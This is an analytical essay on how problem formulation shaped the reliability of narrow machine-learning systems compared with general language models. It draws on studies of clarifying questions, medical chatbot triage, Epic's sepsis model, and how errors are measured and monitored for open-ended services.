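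The questions users could answer tended to be about things they could see or copy, such as an error trace or their Python version. Users could rarely say in what order the program's internal components ran. When the researchers dropped the training reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent, barely better than when the model asked nothing. Even the fully trained model asked many questions whose answers weren't in the original issue. But the issue is only a stand-in for what its author knew, and a real person might know more or have forgotten.

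The order of work in this experiment resembles older problem formulation, because one system finds out what the user needs before another carries out the task. At the car-lead company described earlier, data scientists and business staff spent months on that kind of conversation. In the experiment it takes three questions, but somebody has already decided that the task is to fix a bug and has written tests to check the fix.

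### Well-cited answers to a different question

Many requests have no such test. Deep research agents search the web and academic papers over many steps, then write a long report with citations. Wen and colleagues studied what people leave out of their requests to these agents by collecting two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers, who rewrote their queries until they were satisfied with the answers. Of 203 final queries, 176 included information that the first attempt had lacked. The first attempts most often lacked scope, such as a time period or population (45 percent of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37 percent) and preferences about the answer (33 percent). Three people are a small sample, but their difficulty is familiar, since someone new to a subject may need the report to learn the right search term.

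The researchers removed the same three kinds of information from queries in three benchmarks and tested DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. A language model scored each report by how well it covered what the original query asked for. Removing all three kinds lowered average scores by 60 to 65 percent on one benchmark and by 26 to 53 percent on the others. Removing preferences lowered scores much less than removing scope or terms.

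For the two agents that provided citations, the share of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for didn't change significantly. A reader who checked the references would have found them about as sound as before, even though the report answered a different question.

One original query asked about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The answer still discussed the right drug and its safety, so a hurried reader might not have noticed the change of subject. Some omissions did no harm. An answer about methotrexate for eczema kept its perfect score when the query no longer mentioned the eczema's severity, because the agent covered severe cases anyway.

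When queries lacked all three kinds of information, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 percent of runs, depending on the benchmark. The two agents trained for research asked in at most 2 percent. In most runs, the agents gave no sign of noticing the gaps. Sometimes they stated an assumption and carried on, but reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of the four conditions. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents noticed mainly the worst gaps. A stated assumption still lets the reader see which question the report answers and correct it before asking again.

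### Medical advice for people at home

The experiments with simulated users leave out much of what makes real requests difficult. People don't know which facts matter, may misread a question, and have to decide what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) tested all of this with 1,298 adults in the UK. The participants took part between August and October 2024, using models that are now well out of date.

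Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario's symptoms. Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

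When the researchers gave the models the doctors' full text and the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right course of action just as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

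The transcripts make it possible to separate what people lost in stating the problem from what they lost in using the answer. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 67.0 percent for Llama 3 and 73.2 percent for Command R+, an average of 68.6 percent. Averaged over the three models, the loss before the answer was

$$94.9 - 68.6 = 26.3 \text{ points}$$

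and the loss after it was at least

$$68.6 - 34.5 = 34.1 \text{ points}$$

This division is approximate because a participant could name a condition that the model hadn't mentioned, and some of the loss before the answer came from the models' mistakes. But it suggests that more than half of the loss occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. All of these people had the full scenario in front of them, whereas a real patient would first have to notice the symptoms, possibly while in pain or frightened. Some users also narrowed the conversation by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The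 model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

Users then had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the full set of suggestions. One reason may be that laypeople have difficulty judging the quality of medical answers. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but ten laypeople rated all three about equally well.

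A model's stated confidence may not help people choose either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested how well chatbots judged the urgency of 112 written psychiatric cases and asked how confident they were. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6 percent of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

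Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the human participants, and their results for each scenario did not predict the human results. This is a reason for caution about the studies of agents and software issues above, which relied on simulated users who had the missing information ready and gave it when asked. Asking real users may well recover less of that information.

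### Newer models and the ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies. The researchers wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race and access to care, and collected 960 responses. No patients or lay users took part, so the study tests the advice given on well-written cases and can't measure what people leave out when they describe their symptoms or get wrong when they follow the advice.

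The 52 percent figure represents 33 errors in 64 responses, all about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. It seems to have had trouble with patients who could still talk and drink but were likely to get worse. That is a serious weakness in a service for the public, but the figure doesn't mean ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

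The study also tested each case in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. The measurements raised overall accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent but didn't help in the emergency cases. For a man with a sore throat, ChatGPT Health always recommended staying at home when the case included a negative test for strep, a bacterial throat infection. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses. The researchers counted this as an error, though it is fairly sensible advice when the test result is unknown.

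Details that a patient adds to a message can also affect the recommendation. In cases where two levels of urgency were both reasonable, the recommendation changed in 13.3 percent of responses when the case mentioned someone who had played the symptoms down, compared with 3.3 percent when it included no comment from family or friends. Nearly all of these changes stayed within the range that doctors considered acceptable.

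The test's instructions, which required the model to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask clarifying questions, may have caused some of the errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not retest ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region.

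| Format for the emergency cases | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |

Every error in the ordinary prose answers still advised the patient to get care the same day, though the correct answer was to go to an emergency department immediately. In 60 percent of the prose answers, the model made its advice depend on something it asked the patient to check or report. A patient at home could have replied, but the test ended after one message. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose answers and none of the 25 answers by letter. The format therefore had a large effect, but not always in the same direction, and a single percentage from either format is a poor guide to what a patient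 would experience.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three other recent chatbots on written questions about breathing problems. On 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. These rates can't be compared directly with those for GPT-4o or ChatGPT Health because the cases were different. They also measure only how a model handles a question that someone else has written out clearly.

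Doctors rarely receive such a question from a patient. Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre for diagnostic excellence at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses both Nature Medicine studies in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. Models do well with a structured summary of a case, but someone has to produce it. Ranji points out that working towards a diagnosis from an incomplete account is a central part of medical training. A chatbot could do some of this work by interviewing the patient before giving advice, which might recover much of the 26 points that participants lost in stating the problem. Interviewing would help less with the larger loss, which came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition and the user had to decide whether to believe it.

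## How much of past reliability came from problem formulation

The poor results that agents and chatbots get from incomplete requests suggest a broader argument about what a company gives up when it replaces a narrow pipeline with a general model:

1. Narrow systems in use were reliable.
2. They were reliable inside the scope that people set for them, and much less so outside it.
3. The difference came from problem formulation, rather than from the learning method, the data or the ease of the tasks people chose.
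4. Removing the formulation therefore removes the reliability, unless something else supplies it.

Anyone who has relied on a spam filter will find the first claim easy to accept. The published record supports it less well.

### Counting only the systems that survived

People's impressions of past systems leave out the ones that were cancelled before release. For *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries in early 2022, before general chatbots were in wide use. On average, respondents estimated that about 45 percent of their machine-learning projects had reached production, and a quarter put the share at 20 percent or less. The average is rough because respondents answered from memory and the researchers recruited some of them through their own partner companies. The consulting firm Capgemini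 found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025).

Suppose a company starts 100 projects, puts 45 of them into use, and 40 of those work well. Users see a success rate of 89 percent, but the rate across all the projects the company started is 40 percent. Even the 89 percent may be hard to confirm, since a third of the respondents in a survey by Zimelewicz and colleagues said that fewer than a fifth of deployed projects had their models monitored.

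Pilots have not obviously done better since general models arrived. The MIT report that Fortune describes found no discernible savings or profit from 95 percent of AI pilots. But that figure measures financial results and Capgemini's measures launches, so comparing them can't show whether failure has become more or less common.

Many of the failures seem to have begun with the formulation. *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024 by the American policy institute RAND, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. TechSpot reports that the most common of its five causes of failure was a misunderstood or badly communicated problem. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* repeats one of RAND's examples, in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They want the price with the best profit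 margin, but the data scientists don't know that and may build a model that finds the price at which the most items sell. The other causes were unsuitable data, a focus on using the newest technology rather than solving the problem, weak infrastructure, and tasks that AI could not do.

Most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without managerial roles, as Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out, so they may have been quick to blame their leaders. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes research that relied less on recollection, in which Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues followed software developers at a multinational fashion company from 2019 to 2023. They also found problems in the earliest exchanges between developers and other staff.

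The best-known academic survey of deployment doesn't establish how much formulation mattered compared with other work. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) reviews published case studies and reports problems at every stage, from collecting data to updating a live model. It excludes the formulation of requirements, which a footnote describes as a difficulty common to many fields. Some of the problems it covers are still part of formulation, such as choosing performance measures and obtaining labels. In network security, for example, tools that automatically label internet traffic have mislabelled almost all of it for certain applications. Other problems have little to do with formulation. Developers of a system that helped Atlanta's fire department choose buildings to inspect had to combine 12 datasets that recorded addresses in different formats, and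 errors in matching them could have sent inspectors to the wrong building even if the task was perfectly defined.

The high failure rate weakens the claim that narrow systems were reliable, but it also suggests a benefit of formulation that the four-step argument leaves out. Having to define a task and find labels for it kept some bad systems, though not all, from reaching users. The car-lead company's project ended because its data couldn't support any definition of a good lead, so no dealer ever received a score. With the same data, a general model would have ranked the leads on the first day.

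### A sepsis model that reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff of sepsis, the dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It was a textbook narrow pipeline, with one target, a fixed set of inputs and a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported results as an AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks patients. If $s_+$ is the score of a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis and $s_-$ the score of one who doesn't, then, ignoring ties,

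$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic's figure was between 0.76 and 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan, tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

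In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the gap to how Epic had defined the task. He says Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A prediction could therefore count as correct even when a doctor already suspected sepsis and a warning was no longer much use. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides defined sepsis and its timing differently. As with the health software that predicted cost, testing against the developer's own label could not reveal the problem.

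This case supports the view that formulation matters a lot. It also counts against the idea that a system is reliable merely because someone formulated its task. Epic had made all the choices that a narrow pipeline requires, and some of them were bad.

Not every Epic model performed poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

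| Epic model | Epic's own AUROC | Combined AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The deterioration model did about as well elsewhere as Epic had reported. The original sepsis model performed worst, yet more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, so wide use is poor evidence that a system works.

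### Where performance dropped

If scope explained reliability, a narrow system should do well up to the edge of its scope and badly beyond it. The worked example of a gated service relied on such a sharp boundary. Real measurements mostly compare performance on data from the developers' own sites with performance on data from elsewhere. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review of radiology algorithms, which found that 80 percent did worse on outside data and 24 percent lost more than a tenth of their performance.

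The size of the drop varies widely. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, lists a handwriting model whose accuracy in identifying the disease fell from about 82 percent to between 38 and 65 percent on languages left out of its training. A speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. But a brain scan model was 98.2 percent accurate on scans from an Indian hospital, slightly better than on its original data. Language affects handwriting and speech, but presumably not brain scans.

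Averages can hide this spread. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, models detected an average of 92 percent of lupus cases in studies that tested them only on the studies' own data, and 90 percent in studies that used independent data. But the 95 percent prediction interval for a new study with independent data ran from 32 to 99 percent. Only 9 of the 29 studies used independent data.

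These results show that narrow systems often do worse on unfamiliar data, but a system can also be unreliable within the limits people set for it. Adult patients in American hospitals were within the scope of Epic's sepsis model, yet Patel and colleagues report AUROCs ranging from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Staff at the hospital with the lowest AUROC could have followed every written limit on the model's use and still received nearly worthless scores. A declared scope records where the developer intends a system to work, and someone still has to check whether it does.

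### Was it the formulation?

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 that addressed criticisms of the original's labels and inputs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

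The better formulation may not account for the whole improvement, because Epic had also changed the learning method, from logistic regression to a technique that combines many small decision trees. Each health system then adjusted the new model using records of its own past patients. Any of these changes could have produced much of the gain, and the study did not test a model with only one of them.

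The study's definition of its outcome may also have made the new model look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't rise after the new model was introduced.

Differences among the four sites suggest how much the difficulty of the cases matters. The target was the same everywhere.

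| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 38.9% | 0.82 | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44.2% | 0.85 | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 71.5% | 0.90 | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 60.3% | 0.92 | 35 |

Sepsis that begins before patients come to the hospital is generally easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay, and the model ranked patients better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department. Four sites are too few to prove the connection, and they differed in other ways. At Michigan, for example, the researchers had to exclude 30 percent of sepsis cases because the model can't give a dependable score in the first hour without a blood count. Still, performance on the same task differed by 0.10 between sites, which is large compared with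 the improvement from one version to the next.

Developers also sometimes chose easy tasks, as the data scientist who switched to predicting kidney function did. One of RAND's interviewees said that his teams sometimes had to apply AI to data with patterns so obvious that a few if-then rules would have captured them. Choosing a manageable task is part of problem formulation, so this explanation partly overlaps with the view that formulation made past systems reliable. But it changes what a company should expect from a general model. If a narrow system was reliable because its task was easy, a general model may do that task well too, and poor results on harder requests don't make it worse than a narrow system that never attempted them.

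Staff downstream of the model also supplied some of the reliability. In the 2021 Michigan study, the original sepsis model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. All but 183 of those 843 received timely antibiotics, so the model could have given staff a useful early warning for at most 7 percent of sepsis patients. Judging the system by how well the hospital treated sepsis would have mostly meant judging its doctors and nurses. The newer model also depends on staff. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis, and Wong and colleagues recommend bedside checks by nurses or team meetings to identify which patients do.

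Labelled data may explain more of the remaining difference than a clear definition does. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical notes did substantially better than larger general models prompted with instructions and examples, even when labelled data for the task was limited. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found a similar gap on BC5-Disease, a test of finding disease names in medical text, where GPT-4 had an F1 score of 71.3 and the best specialised model had 90.0.

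In both comparisons the general model also had a defined task. People had already decided what to look for, which answers were correct and how to score them, so formulation can't explain the narrow models' advantage, which most likely came from training on medical text and labelled examples. Collecting 10,000 labels is data work, separate from the formulation work of deciding what a label means, so a company that keeps its written definitions but throws away its labelled examples could lose much of the benefit. These models are several generations old, and current general models may well have closed the gap.

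### General models against specialised medical tools

The most direct challenge to the claim that removing formulation removes reliability is a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York health system, published in Nature Medicine on June 12, 2026. The study compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the argument that followed.

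The general models did better than the clinical products on all three tests. On questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4 percent and OpenEvidence 89.6 percent, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0 percent and the clinical products just over 61 and 62 percent. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the answers to these published questions. The researchers therefore added 100 questions that physicians had asked at work, and had three physicians from a panel of 12 rate each answer without knowing its source. The physicians also rated the general models higher. The clinical products did only about as well as the AI summary in Google Search, according to CED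 Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the tests were contaminated and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its interests as the journal required.

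Later that month, a second study reached the opposite conclusion. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialties. For systems $A$ and $B$, the researchers calculated a win difference,

$$\Delta_{A,B} = P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A)$$

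where $A \succ B$ means that a physician preferred $A$'s answer, and averaged it over each system's three opponents. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, completeness and how easily a reader could verify the answer.

| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
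| Source of the physicians' questions | A general chatbot | OpenEvidence |
| Number of those questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians judging | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| Better-rated systems | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the questions came from the same kind of system that won. Feng and colleagues suggest that physicians may use the two kinds of tool for different purposes. If so, each set of questions would favour the kind of tool that people already used for them. This can't fully explain the results, because physicians in the second study also preferred OpenEvidence on HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin.

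The second study also has weaknesses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2 percent of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and those without one preferred its answers less strongly. Length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4 percent of its comparisons, and every system scored positively for accuracy when its answer was longer.

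Smaller studies also conflict. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports that blinded raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a product certified as a medical device in Europe. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology 8.3 out of 10 on simulated cases and general models 5.6 to 7.8.

None of these four studies compares a general model with an older narrow pipeline. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are built on language models and take questions in ordinary words. Their makers have added medical sources and other adjustments but haven't fixed a target variable or a short list of answers. The results therefore help show whether medical customisation helps, which seems to depend on the questions and the judges. They provide much less evidence about what happens when nobody defines the task.

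The physicians had also defined much of the problem themselves. One example question in the second study was which routine laboratory tests patients should have each year after bariatric surgery. It specifies the patients, the timing and the kind of answer wanted. A layperson who feels tired two years after the operation might not think to mention the surgery. Good answers to the physician's question are consistent with the poor results of the British participants who consulted chatbots about symptoms, because only the physician had medical training to draw on when formulating the question.

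Research on prompting suggests that developers can restore some of the earlier problem formulation without training a new model. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that gives a general model well-chosen worked examples and combines several of its attempts. Medprompt matched or beat specially trained medical models on standard tests. The paper also cites a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks from real clinical data, in which even the strongest were unreliable. General models can evidently do without some kinds of specialisation and still be unreliable on routine hospital records.

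### What kind of estimate is possible

None of these studies gives a percentage of past reliability that came from problem formulation. Such a percentage would be hard to interpret even with perfect data, because the value of a good definition depends on what else a system has. Imagine a company that tests four versions of the same system:

| | Few labelled examples | Many labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
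| Careless definition | 60% correct | 65% correct |
| Careful definition | 70% correct | 90% correct |

Together, the careful definition and the extra examples add 30 points. If the company improves the definition first, formulation adds 10 points, a third of the total. If it collects the examples first, formulation adds 25 points, or five-sixths. Averaging the two orders gives 58 percent, but that figure is a convention, because much of the gain requires both the definition and the examples.

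Researchers can still measure what one part of the formulation contributes by changing only that part. The health programme experiment did this by replacing cost with chronic conditions as the label. Epic could do something similar by using its old and new learning methods to train models on both the old and the new definitions of sepsis, then testing all four models at the same hospitals.

A company replacing a narrow system could run a smaller version of this test. It would give the general model the same cases twice, once with a plain request and once with the old definition, limits and permitted answers written into the instructions. If $O$ is the old system's score, $S$ the general model's score with the specified task and $G$ its score with the plain request, then

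$$O - G = (O - S) + (S - G)$$

The last term is the effect of the written formulation on the general model. The term before it covers every other difference between the two systems, including labelled training data, and is negative if the general model is better. The company would need to score all three against a standard that experts have checked, because the old system's own labels would hide mistakes like Epic's.

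Published experiments have measured each term separately. GPT-4's shortfall in finding disease names gives an $O - S$ of 18.7 points, and removing the goal from office tasks in AM-Bench gives an $S - G$ of 64 points. These figures come from different tasks, models and scoring methods, so their sum would be meaningless.

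## Measuring and monitoring errors without a fixed task

Measuring an error rate requires defining a population of cases, deciding what a right answer to each would be, and counting the answers that fall short. A credit-scoring team settles the first two before it trains a model. Its population might be everyone who opened a card account in a given year, and the right answer for each is whether they defaulted within two years, so errors are easy to count. A company that runs a chatbot can't predict what people will ask next month, and for many of their requests nobody has decided what a right answer would contain.

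### Targeted, properly scoped and reproducible tests

Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed task helps make an evaluation targeted, properly scoped and reproducible. A test is targeted if it measures the job developers trained the system to do. It is properly scoped if it covers the inputs the system will receive and the ways it will be used. It is reproducible if another evaluator, given the same inputs, outputs and measures, gets the same result.

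Developers train a general model to predict text and then to satisfy raters, neither of which is the specific task a customer needs done. Evaluators therefore pick a broad ability, such as reasoning, and write questions meant to represent it, often multiple-choice ones. Wang and colleagues think scores on such questions are only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. In the British medical experiment, for example, the chatbots did much better alone than with the people using them. Test questions also can't cover everything a user might ask a general model, whereas a lender can sample past applicants and expect next year's to resemble them.

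Results are also harder to repeat. A general model may answer the same question differently on a second try, and a new system prompt or further training can change how it handles what looks like the same task. This is the easiest problem to fix, because an evaluator can record the exact model and prompt, ask each question 20 times and publish the average, though this doesn't show how the model handles questions that the test left out.

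### How the mix of requests changes the score

Overall accuracy is an average across kinds of request. If $w_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$ and $a_k$ is the model's accuracy on them, then

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Take a model that is 98 percent accurate on general facts and 70 percent accurate on local rules. When 90 percent of requests are about general facts, it scores

$$0.9 \times 98 + 0.1 \times 70 = 95.2\%$$

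When questions about local rules rise from 10 to 50 percent of requests, the model's overall score falls to 84 percent. Its error rate more than triples, from 4.8 to 16 percent, although the model hasn't changed. A change in the mix can also hide a failure. If those questions fell back to 10 percent of requests, the model could get every one of them wrong and its overall score would still rise, from 84 to 88.2 percent.

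The US midterm elections of November 2026 changed the mix of conversations within weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in mid-October, put elections and voting at about 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share at more than 5 percent on Election Day. With the invented accuracies above, 70 percent on elections and 98 percent on everything else, overall accuracy would fall only from 97.9 to 96.6 percent. But wrong answers about elections would rise from about 150 to 1,500 in every 100,000 conversations, on the day when voters had the least time to discover a mistake.

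Election questions also differ from one another. Anthropic found that most people wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding. A model's accuracy on registration deadlines is a poor guide to how well it helps people decide.

### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

A test may contain no failures simply because they are rare. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

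$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.0099$$

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At a 1 percent failure rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would still fail 10,000 times a day.

The bound holds only for the population the evaluator sampled. If the 300 requests follow the 90/10 mix, about 30 concern local rules, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate on local rules is below about 10 percent. A sample with no requests in Spanish gives no bound for Spanish speakers. Asking one question 300 times gives a bound only for that question.

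### Drift alarms in narrow pipelines

Populations keep changing after launch, which engineers call drift. In a narrow pipeline, they save a reference distribution, a record of what the inputs looked like during testing, and compare each new batch with it. If the difference passes a threshold, an alarm goes off and someone investigates, gathering new labels and retraining the model if necessary.

*DriftGuard* (2026) applies this routine to a classifier that detects toxic comments. It breaks comments into short runs of characters and compares their frequencies in a reference batch, $P$, and a new batch, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

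$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} KL(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Here $KL$ is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, $D$ is 0 for identical batches and 1 for batches with nothing in common. For the two kinds of request above, $D$ is about 0.38 when the mix changes from 90/10 to 50/50. $D$ would be the same if the model were equally accurate on both kinds and the change did no harm.

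*DriftGuard* therefore adds narrower monitors for harmful comments aimed at particular groups, the classifier's confidence, the amount of toxicity it predicts, and the toxic comments it misses. Counting missed comments requires correct labels, which the researchers had in their experiments, but a live service might have to rely on delayed reviews or disagreement between models.

Narrow systems often lacked such labels too. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that labels may arrive late or never, so engineers mostly watch proxies. Only two of its sources monitored concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and right answers. A lender faces concept drift when a recession makes people with the same debts default more often. The applications look the same as before, and the lender may not learn the outcomes for two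 years.

### What open requests take away from the alarm

An operator of a general model can compute $D$ on its users' requests, but it has no approved pattern of use to compare them with. New topics arrive every day, and most are harmless. A company that rents its model may also be unable to retrain it, so it might respond to an alarm by rewriting the system prompt or adding a gate.

Drift can occur even when the requests stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other sources, including the model, its document retrieval system, its tools, and its refusal policy. The paper treats monitoring as deciding when to raise an alarm, with a trade-off between false alarms and delay. The operator must first define the quantity to monitor, and for an open service this is harder than deciding when to raise the alarm.

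*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes monitoring in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The system uses structured descriptions of requests, so engineers can compare distributions without reading what people wrote. These descriptions provide some information about user satisfaction, but the paper leaves the question of how they relate to measures of answer quality for future work. The system can therefore detect changes in what people ask for, but engineers need other evidence to tell whether the answers have become worse.

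### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Outsiders who want an error rate for a chatbot have to define the task themselves. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good did this before the midterms, in a study its founder describes in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took popular questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word into ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

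An answer to a question about voting logistics failed if it contained an inaccurate or outdated fact. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers failed, but the rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven services supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 percent. A voter who uses one service therefore learns little from the overall rate.

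The questions limit the result because they come from autocomplete, which reflects what people type into a search engine. People may write longer messages to a chatbot, add details about themselves and ask follow-up questions.

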